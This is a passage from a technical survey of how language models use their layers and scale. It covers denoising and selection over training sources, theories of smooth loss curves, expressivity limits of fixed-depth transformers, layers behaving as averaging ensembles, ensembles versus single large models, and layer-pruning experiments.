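Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways, which they call denoising, selection and generalisation. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could already know, and trained language models on text by simulated experts.

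Denoising is the vote described above. In one test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if they seldom write about it. If 90 people out of 100 believe a legal myth but only the ten lawyers discuss the subject, the text about it will be right. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy when each expert knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

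Generalisation is needed when no expert knows the answer. In the Kilimanjaro example, one person may know the country and another its capital, but a vote between them can't produce the combined fact. Abreu and colleagues tested a billion-parameter model on such questions. It had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, against 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing this fact down turns generalisation into selection, because each half is a fact that some expert knows.

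These results suggest that a network can combine facts internally, though this one did it poorly. They also suggest that scale alone doesn't explain the gains, since every gain depended on who wrote the training text and what they wrote about.

### Smooth curves without averaging

Averaging more estimates shrinks the error smoothly, much as a model's loss falls with size. This similarity is the main theoretical appeal of the claim that language models work by averaging many noisy estimates, but other processes produce the same curve.

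Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. It either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose that the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(a+1)). After the network has learned n skills, the loss that remains above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

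Σ k^(−(a+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−a) / a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, N, and the remaining loss is proportional to 1/N^a, which is the size term in the Chinchilla formula. Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by training small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

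The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a certain size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Several skills might contribute to each prediction, though Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study in which sorting examples into groups revealed sudden improvements that the average loss had hidden.

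Another weakness is that the theory treats skills as independent, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues ignores how skills build on one another. How fast the loss falls also depends on how the network learns the skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), if the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−1.5), the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time when rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, and as the inverse square root when the network learns skills one at a time and each takes equally long.

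A different explanation is that wider networks do better because their concepts interfere less, which doesn't require any two components to estimate the same thing. A network with a width of 4,096 has to represent far more than 4,096 words and concepts. It can give each one a direction in the vector and let the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. When one concept is active, the overlap falsely activates others a little. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that when many directions are spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it is proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. Across four families of language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 for width, close to the predicted 1.

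Liu, Liu and Gore cite an earlier averaging theory in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so that the loss is again inversely proportional to width. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, but the exponent alone would not be enough to tell which of the two theories applies.

The match can even be exact. Suppose one model averages m + 1 independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1, so its average has a variance of 1/(m+1). Another has learned the first m skills in a list where the k-th skill is needed on 1/(k(k+1)) of all questions (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on). The fraction of questions it can't answer is also 1/(m+1). With m = 9, both error measures are 0.1. But the first model is usually slightly wrong on any given question, while the second answers 90% of questions perfectly and fails on the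 rest. Researchers have to look at individual questions or inside the network to tell the two models apart.

Exponents can still rule out some explanations. Liu calculates that the part of the loss due to limited depth should be proportional to 1/depth if layers average, and to 1/depth³ if they approximate a smooth process in small steps. If layers built on one another ideally, this part of the loss could fall exponentially. The exponent fitted to the Chinchilla data is 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging over the other two but does not exclude a mechanism nobody has considered.

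The theories also differ on what determines the exponent. In the quantization model, it depends on how often the training text requires each skill. In Liu's explanations, it depends mainly on the network's design and should be nearly the same for many kinds of text. Training similar networks on text with different skill frequencies could therefore help to test these theories.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

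Other theoretical work examines what a transformer could compute even with the best possible parameters. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds using simple units that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A majority vote is one example of such a unit. Without a chain of thought, a fixed-depth transformer can therefore compute only what a fixed number of rounds of voting can, although later rounds can use the results of earlier ones.

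In one task, a ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row, and a model must find it after a long list of instructions for rearranging the cups. Each instruction acts on the arrangement left by the previous ones. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that extra width does not remove this limit unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the list.

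Extra depth helps much more. A network can combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so a list of 1,000 takes about ten rounds. This is compositional computation because each round uses the results of the last. By Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation, 32 layers are enough for roughly 100 instructions and 80 layers for hundreds of thousands. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them.

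To test what transformers learn in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained them on sequences of such rearrangements and measured how long a sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. By their fitted trends, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while quadrupling the depth raises it to about 310, although both changes quadruple the number of parameters in the layers. On this task, the benefit of adding parameters therefore depends heavily on whether they add width or depth, and averaging alone could not explain the advantage of depth.

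### Why more voters cannot replace more steps

A model can also gain steps by writing a chain of thought. In the cup problem, it could write down the ball's position after each instruction instead of working through the whole list at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much written steps add to what a slightly idealised transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small at most. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cup problem for lists of any length. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

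Asking many copies of a model for short answers does not have the same effect as one long chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) studies puzzles in which a network of linked points has two separate parts. The model sees the links in jumbled order and has to decide which of two points is connected to a given starting point, so a guess is right half the time. Under a standard conjecture, one sufficiently long chain of thought can always solve the puzzle, but a majority vote over chains of fixed length stays close to 50% accuracy on large puzzles, even if the number of voters grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. Counting votes is itself a TC⁰ operation, so a majority vote over shallow computations is still a shallow computation.

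They also analysed a simplified solver that can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. Suppose each part of the puzzle is a single path of 20 links and the three named points are ends of paths. The solver can always find the answer with 19 lookups, but with nine or fewer it is right exactly half the time. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote among solvers that are right half the time does not become more accurate as more of them are added.

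Many of these limits depend on unproved conjectures, though *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues proved some limits for multi-layer transformers in 2024 without such conjectures. The limits also concern the hardest cases at unlimited length. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, but notes that a parallel method might solve most cases that occur in practice, or come close enough.

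The theory therefore proves that some problems require composition, but it doesn't show how often language models use it. This is compatible with Liu's view that averaging across layers is inefficient but robust, and with Liu's suggestion that models can get the extra depth for complex problems by reasoning at length in text.

### Predictions to test

Averaging and composition imply different results when researchers change a network or its task. The table compares their pure forms, but a real network may average on most tokens and compose on a few. "Harder" problems need more steps that depend on one another. The figure for a removed layer assumes that the depth part of the loss is proportional to 1/depth. The figure for harder problems assumes that each step is right 95% of the time and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

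| Change | If layers average | If layers compose |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network with more layers | Loss falls smoothly with diminishing returns; doubling the depth halves the depth part | Longer chains of dependent steps become solvable; loss could fall much faster |
| Removing a layer | Slight damage across all tasks; losing one of 32 layers raises the depth part by about 3% | Severe damage to tasks that need that layer's result, little to others |
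| Harder problems | Accuracy depends on noise and shared errors, not directly on the number of steps | Accuracy falls with every step, to about 36% after 20, and collapses when the model runs out of steps |
| Voting over repeated samples | Varying errors cancel and shared ones remain, whatever the number of steps | Occasional slips cancel if each sample has enough steps; otherwise voting does not help |

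## Whether larger models behave like averages of smaller ones

The idea that a network's layers average rather than build on one another comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied networks in which each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, as a transformer's layers do. Data can pass through a block or bypass it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output, and 54 blocks give 2^54. They proposed that such a network works like a collection of shallower networks, one for each route.

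To test this, they trained a 54-block network to classify small photographs and then deleted blocks. Deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer of a conventional network, which has no bypasses, reduced it to guessing. The error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks, much as a committee gets slightly worse with each member who leaves. *Multi-Residual Networks*, also from 2016, replaced depth with parallel branches. It reports that a 14-layer network with ten branches misclassified 6.42% of test images, while two 110-layer designs with the same number of parameters misclassified 6.37% and 6.61%. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth still helped.

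However, the routes share blocks, so they are not independent voters. A route through several blocks also composes them, applying each block to the output of the previous one. Sorting photographs may also need fewer dependent steps than following an argument, so these results could not settle how language models use their layers.

### Three ways to use depth

Liu and colleagues, who traced the benefit of extra layers in language models to averaging, compare three possibilities. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a more abstract result from the one before, perhaps working from grammar to meaning to inference. In procedural assembly, the layers move the vector along a smooth path in small steps, and a deeper network takes smaller steps. In ensemble averaging, each layer estimates the whole correction that the vector needs. The three predict different things about a network with n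 layers:

| | Effect of extra layers | Updates by neighbouring layers | Part of the loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | New, higher-level results | Stop early on easy tokens | Depends on the data; may fall exponentially |
| Procedural assembly | Smaller, more accurate steps | Point in similar directions | Proportional to 1/n³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | More estimates of the same thing | Point in largely unrelated directions | Proportional to 1/n |

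### Measurements in trained models

Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the vector in the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees, and most of the middle layers by about 26 degrees each. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the other 0.4%, the vector almost stopped changing in the middle layers. The tokens they inspected from this group were the first tokens of documents, where the model has no earlier text to use.

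Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen2.5 models behaved similarly, and so, less clearly, did OPT models. This does not fit compositional assembly, under which many easy tokens should have finished early, and a deep model should have resembled a shallow one in its early layers and added new kinds of processing after them.

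These measurements are evidence against a strict hierarchy in which every layer adds a new level of abstraction. They are weaker evidence about composition in general, because an angle measures how far a layer turned the vector, not what information it added. For example, two layers could turn a vector by the same angle even if one retrieved a country and the other retrieved its capital.

The directions of the updates help to distinguish averaging from smooth refinement. If the vector followed a smooth path, neighbouring updates should point in nearly the same direction. In Pythia the angles between them were large, which suggests that the path was not smooth.

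For the loss, Liu and colleagues split the size term of the Chinchilla formula into one term for width, m, and another for depth, n:

L = c_m/m^a + c_n/n^b + c_D/D^d + L_0

They fitted this formula to 203 data points from the Chinchilla models, after setting aside the 40 with the highest losses, most of which came from early in training. The fit gave exponents of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. When they excluded the first and last layers from the count, because those layers behave differently, the depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2. The formula's predictions were off by only 0.4% on average, even for points they had held out of the fit.

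The good fit does not establish that the formula is right. It is a proposal based on earlier work, not a derived result, and it leaves out any interaction between width and depth. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as the 0.67 power of width, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The precision of the depth exponent is also unclear. Refitting the formula to 200 resampled versions of the data gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, far smaller than the ±0.3 from the main fit.

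### From independent errors to an inverse law

The averaging explanation predicts an exponent of exactly 1. Suppose that n layers share the work of correcting the vector equally:

1. Each layer supplies about 1/n of the correction, so its error is also of order 1/n, and the variance of that error is of order 1/n².
2. If the layers' errors are independent, their variances add up. The total variance is n × 1/n² = 1/n, and the typical total error is its square root, 1/√n.
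3. Near its lowest point the loss is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small error raises it in proportion to the square of the error. The square of 1/√n is 1/n.

Going from 16 layers to 64 therefore halves the typical error, from 1/4 to 1/8 in suitable units, and cuts this part of the loss to a quarter. The argument depends on the layers' errors being independent, just as Condorcet's theorem depends on independent votes. If every layer made the same error, the total error would be n × 1/n = 1 at any depth, and extra layers would not help.

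Under smooth refinement, loss would fall much faster with depth. A network that follows a curve in n straight steps strays from it by about 1/n² at each step. If these errors are independent, they add up to about √n × 1/n² = 1/n^1.5, and squaring this total gives a loss proportional to 1/n³. Doubling the depth would then cut the part of the loss that depends on depth to an eighth.

However, if training has not finished, each layer's step also differs from the intended one by a random amount of order 1/n. These errors add up exactly as in the averaging case, so a partly trained network that refines smoothly would also show a loss proportional to 1/n.

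### Students with known teachers

To study each mechanism separately, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks, or students, with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher of the same design. In one version, all the teacher's layers had identical weights, so its vector followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the path resembled a random walk, which a shallower student cannot copy step by step.

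The depth exponent stayed close to 1 for students of the random teacher under all the conditions tested, but reached about 3 for students of the smooth teacher when training ran to completion. In a further experiment, the students could take a more accurate kind of step, which first estimates the midpoint. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher and stayed near 1 with the random one, which supports the distinction because more accurate steps help only when there is a smooth path to follow.

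But the smooth teacher also produced an exponent near 1 when it put nearly all its probability on a few answers, because its students learned so slowly that they were still improving when training stopped. Text often has one very likely next word too, so unfinished smooth refinement is a serious rival explanation for the Chinchilla result. Liu and colleagues set it aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after training converges. Neighbouring updates in Pythia point in unrelated directions, which also supports averaging, but less strongly than it first appears, because even students of the smooth teacher made updates that were far from parallel. The students also lacked attention, which a language model's layers use to gather information from earlier words. Liu and colleagues therefore call averaging only the likely cause.

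### Why layers might make similar estimates

Training does not instruct layers to duplicate one another's work, so the averaging account needs a reason why they would. A follow-up from the same group suggests one. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, trained simplified transformers to find the two examples in a list that most resembled a query, and to return the average of their labels. Ordinary attention can put nearly all its weight on the few relevant examples. Each layer learned to do this in much the same way, with small errors of its own. The loss of a network with n layers was then

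C + (A − C)/n

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's estimate and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. C measures what the layers get wrong together. Extra layers shrink only the remainder, A − C, and in these experiments the part of the loss above its floor fell roughly as 1/n for every kind of data tested.

Linear attention, a simpler mechanism that cannot focus on a few examples, stopped improving after one or two layers on this task. On an easier task it kept improving with more layers, at a rate that depended on the statistics of the data, as an earlier theory by Bordelon and colleagues predicted. In that theory, a few layers can learn the strongest patterns in the data, but weaker patterns need more.

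The design of the main experiments largely forced the layers to average. No layer could change the stored examples that later layers used, so the network was mathematically equivalent to n predictors working side by side. The experiments therefore show that attention can produce similar estimates, but not that it does so when layers can build on each other's work. Peng and colleagues saw signs of the same law after they relaxed the restriction, but they have no clear theory for that case and say averaging may not be the dominant mechanism in real language models.

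### Groups of layers with different jobs

Liu and colleagues themselves allow that layers may form groups that do different jobs, with the layers within each group averaging. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, so the model no longer answered correctly. Then they restored the original vectors one at a time, each for a single word at a single layer, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

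Two groups of Pythia-12B's 36 layers stood out. In the earlier group, restoring the vector at the landmark's name brought the answer back, while in the later group the vector had to be restored at "downtown". The earlier layers seem to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and the later ones to select the city from those facts, so the later layers depend on the earlier ones' output. Within each group, recovery varied from layer to layer without a clear trend, which the researchers interpret as several layers doing the same work noisily. Published traces of three other models suggest that such groups span more layers in deeper networks.

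This result comes from one sentence in one model. The five smaller Pythia models also tested gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise. The method also has trouble showing that layers duplicate one another. Each restored vector contains everything the earlier layers added, so the answer may come back at several layers in a row because the information is still there, not because each layer computed it.

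When a network combines averaging with composition, the 1/n law describes what further layers add to a network that already works, but not how much of its existing performance depends on composition. Suppose a task needs two dependent steps and a network devotes half its layers to each. Doubling the depth gives each step twice as many layers, and the loss falls through averaging, even though the network would fail without composition.

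Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide composition. Suppose one token in 500 needs a long chain of dependent steps, and a model with too few layers gives the right token a probability 20 times lower than a deeper model would. This raises its loss on that token by about 3, but its average loss by only 0.006. The fitted formula's typical error is larger, at 0.4%, or about 0.01 at a loss of 2.5. A complete failure on such tokens could therefore go undetected in the fit, even if they included the decisive steps of every proof in the text.

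### One large network or several small ones

Researchers can also test the averaging idea without looking at layers. If a large model were simply an average of smaller ones, the averaged predictions of separately trained small models with the same total parameter count should be equally good.

In some simple settings, larger models behave almost like averages of smaller ones. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that ensembles perform about as well as single larger models with the same total number of parameters, both for neural networks and for random-feature models, which learn only how to weight a set of randomly generated features. One reason is that averaging M models and making one model M times larger both divide the variance by about M. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that dividing a fixed number of random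 features among several models never beats putting them all in one, provided that the penalty on large weights is set to its best value.

Splitting a network into two narrower ones hurts performance more when the network is very small. In the experiments of *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023), one network of width 2 did much better than two of width 1 together, and one of width 4 did slightly better than two of width 2. At width 20, one network did no better than two of width 10. A network may need a certain size before it can do the task at all, and averaging networks that are all too small cannot make up for that. In an image-recognition test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), adding networks to an ensemble stopped helping noticeably after the third, and the remaining error depended on how wide the networks were.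 *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) predicts that one network is the better choice on a small budget and several on a large one, because a single network gains less and less from extra width.

The most thorough comparison for language models is *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which tests ensembles of two or three models against single models with the same total number of parameters or training computation. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the single large model, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

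They explain both results by dividing a model's avoidable loss (the loss above the floor) into a part that averaging over many similar models would remove and a part that the models share. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. With N parameters, the removable part fell as N^(−0.08) to N^(−0.20), depending on the model family, and the shared part as N^(−0.17) to N^(−0.33). Averaging therefore removes a growing fraction of the avoidable loss, but that fraction was still only 13% to 33% when they extended the curves to a trillion parameters.

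A rough calculation shows why that is seldom enough. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as N^(−0.25), which is within the measured range. Doubling the size of one model then removes 16% of it. An ensemble of two separate models achieves about half the reduction of an unlimited ensemble, so it beats the doubled model only if an unlimited ensemble would remove more than 32%. Only the top of the projected range is that high. The projection also depends on the loss floor, whose exact value is unknown. If the floor were zero, the removable fraction would shrink with size in all four public model families tested this way.

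In these conditions, a large model does something that an average of smaller ones does not. This counts against the strong form of the mechanism claim, in which size helps only by supplying more voters. It doesn't show that the extra ability is step-by-step reasoning, since a larger model can also store more facts and represent concepts with less overlap. For the reliability claim, the large amount of error that similar models share matters more, because comparing their answers shows a user only where they disagree, and most of their avoidable error comes from mistakes they share.

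Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between models during training, but it did not help. The models disagreed more, mainly because each had become worse. Shared training also reduces useful disagreement. Copies of one model that separated halfway through training varied only about 37% as much as models trained separately from the start.

Two findings qualify the picture. The models' disagreement faded most slowly on hard tokens, where many continuations were plausible, so averaging may remain useful longest there. On specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs, the models disagreed several times more, and some ensembles outperformed the larger model.

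### When text is scarce

The comparison often gives the opposite result when developers have plenty of computation but little text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect this situation to become common, because the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by about 3%. They trained models on just 200 million tokens, repeating the text many times. With the usual settings, the models soon overfit, meaning they learned accidental details of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. Raising the penalty on large weights to as much as 30 times the standard value solved this, and larger models again had lower losses.

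They then estimated the lowest loss each strategy could ever reach:

| Strategy with 200 million tokens | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| One ever larger model, strong penalty | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

The limits are extrapolations, but three models of 300 million parameters were enough to get below 3.43 in practice. If the fitted curve is right, no single model of any size should match them on this text.

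Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage with 100 million tokens. Four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same computation, so they gave the correct next token a probability about 17% higher on average. Their theory, which covers a simpler kind of model, divides the error of an ensemble of E models into a shared part and a part proportional to 1/E, as Peng and colleagues do for layers. When training repeats the same text for long enough, the shared part stays bounded, while the part that varies between models, which averaging removes, keeps growing. This fits an otherwise odd result from Kim and colleagues, who found that the best members for a large ensemble had trained longer and with a weaker penalty than the best single model, and so were individually more overfitted.

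Adding models and enlarging one model are thus different ways to spend computation. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, note that a larger model overfits sooner, while further members usually reduce overfitting. From their experiments they estimate that it becomes worthwhile to train at least two models once the computation exceeds about

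1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 operations

where U is the number of different tokens available. For 100 million tokens this is about 2 × 10^19 operations, or some 7,000 times what Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies for that much text. For 10 trillion tokens it would be around 7 × 10^28, still about 2,000 times the Chinchilla budget, though their largest dataset had only 400 million tokens and the formula may not hold so far away. By this estimate, ensembles pay off only for developers who have far more computation than their text would normally justify.

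When training text is scarce, several fairly large models can together replace a larger one, but their size still matters. Kim and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of models with 150 million parameters would do worse than the best single large model.

The results also complicate the credit claim. Two systems with the same text, number of parameters and computation can differ clearly in loss because one developer trained a single network and the other trained several. A much smaller model can then keep most of this advantage. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million parameters into one new model of that size, using a mixture of their output and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of its size.

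## What removing and comparing layers shows

Removing a few layers from a language model should barely affect its performance if the layers are interchangeable voters, just as a poll of a thousand people is hardly less accurate without ten of them. But if each layer works on the results of earlier ones, removing a layer should disrupt whatever depends on it. Researchers can test this by deleting layers from a trained model (pruning) and checking what it can still do. The results are relevant to the mechanism claim but offer little evidence about credit or reliability.

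The comparison with a poll is only partly right, because deleting a layer also changes the input to every later layer. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) therefore expected deletion to do the least harm late in the network and where layers barely change the vector. So a harmless deletion may mean that the layer duplicated other layers' work, as a voter does, or that it did very little.

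### Early evidence that models can spare layers

The first results supported the "many noisy voters" picture. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied Veit and colleagues' deletion test to a transformer and found that removing any single layer except the first barely raised the perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

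Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original models' top predictions. Swapping did less harm than deleting, so the order of neighbouring layers often matters little. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions in every model.

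Lad and colleagues, like Veit and colleagues, attribute this robustness partly to shallow sub-networks that work in parallel. In their account, though, the network has four stages. Early layers join word fragments into words and names, middle layers build features of the meaning, later layers turn these into predictions, and the last ones suppress unlikely tokens. Only the third stage is explicitly an ensemble, and it depends on the two before it, so they don't describe the whole network as a vote.

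Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers. For each block length, they found the block whose input and output vectors were closest in direction, deleted it, and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Llama 2 models kept most of their score until 45–55% of their layers were gone. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

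Beyond these limits, the scores dropped abruptly to the level of guessing, whereas Veit and colleagues had seen a gradual decline. After retraining, however, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where the MMLU scores collapsed. But Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed.

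Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deeper layers might be needed for reasoning or whenever a model writes many tokens before it answers. To separate these explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. The score again stayed level as they removed layers, which they took as initial evidence that the pruning had harmed reasoning, not long generation in general. The test is weak, though, because the unpruned model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, against 69% when it answered directly. A level score therefore does not show that pruned models can still use long reasoning well.

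### Whether deeper models compute anything new

A deeper model could use its extra layers to combine more intermediate results, or it could spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs of each in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K.

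They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the vector it was added to. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and stayed low until the last few layers. They then ran each problem with and without one layer and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the final prediction about as much. The later layers therefore do useful work mostly without relying on one another, much like voters.

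In a further test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model processed the earlier part of the text, then measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, so these layers do not seem to produce intermediate results that the model uses later in the text. The researchers conclude that they mainly adjust the probabilities for the next token.

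Harder problems did not seem to use more of the network. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average position of the layers, weighted by how strongly each one influences later computation. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They also followed a short calculation through Llama 3.1 8B. Every number in it mattered until about the middle of the network, and they found no sign that later steps took place in later layers.

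These tests used only 20 examples for each level of difficulty, and the traces for a question that combined two facts were less clear than those for arithmetic. A calculation with more steps also doesn't always need more layers, since a network can add several numbers at once. Csordás and colleagues found no extra composition on harder problems, but their results don't rule out composition in general. Layers in the first half responded strongly to the loss of earlier ones, so they may well build on each other's results.

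Researchers compared a shallow Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, to a deeper one with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicted the deep model's vector from the shallow model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If the deep model had repeated the shallow one's work and then added new stages, its last layers should have been hard to predict.

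Csordás and colleagues describe the deep model as a stretched-out version of the shallow one that takes smaller steps. This counts against the idea that additional layers mostly add new stages, but it doesn't quite fit the averaging picture either. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of depth to many separate estimates, whereas smaller steps along one path would be smooth refinement. A map that predicts the vectors well on average could also miss a computation the deep model uses only occasionally.

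The cause may lie in the training. Csordás and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems alone, and these did use later layers for later steps. A transformer can evidently learn to use its depth this way, even if training on general text does little to encourage this. When they instead fine-tuned a Llama model on such problems, most of their tests showed no shift toward this pattern.

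In December 2025, Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended the comparison in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They looked for the point where the layers' updates switch from tending to erase what is in the residual stream to tending to reinforce it. The table gives the share of layers up to that point in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. AIME, the hardest of the three tests, is a mathematics contest for high-school students.

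| Parameters | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The share does not grow steadily with the size of the model or the difficulty of the test. On puzzles about family relations, though, some models seem to use more layers for harder cases. The share was no higher in versions of these models trained to write long chains of thought. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

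Even when the share of layers before the turning point stays constant, their number grows with the size of the model. On GSM8K, the turning point came after about 21 layers in the smallest model and 47 in the largest, but the count doesn't show whether the additional layers did anything new. The measure is also rough. When Hu and colleagues used another definition, based on how early the model's prediction approaches its final form, most of the shares rose to between 75% and 95%. One model's share was 75% and 89% on the other two tests but 7% on GSM8K, and they acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

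### Where missing layers do damage

By late 2025, other researchers had found tasks that models could do only with nearly all their layers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which normally solve more problems when they can write longer chains of thought. They removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36, and from s1.1-7B, and let the models write between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on mathematics and science problems.

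With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still did better when it could write more. With two or three removed, its accuracy fell sharply and extra tokens no longer helped much. Removing one layer badly hurt the smaller s1.1-7B's accuracy, and with two removed, its accuracy stayed level or even fell as it wrote more. On MMLU, by contrast, Qwen3-8B declined only gradually. Its AIME score was near zero once Wang and colleagues had removed a tenth of its layers, using a common pruning method that picks the layers with the least effect on the vector.

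Many of the pruned models got stuck repeating themselves. One repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83,521 − 17, which is true but didn't help solve the problem. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a loop if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. With the same pruning method, removing one layer from Qwen3-8B raised the share of its answers that looped from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Retraining on worked solutions removed nearly all the loops, but the models remained well below their original accuracy and still gained less from longer reasoning.

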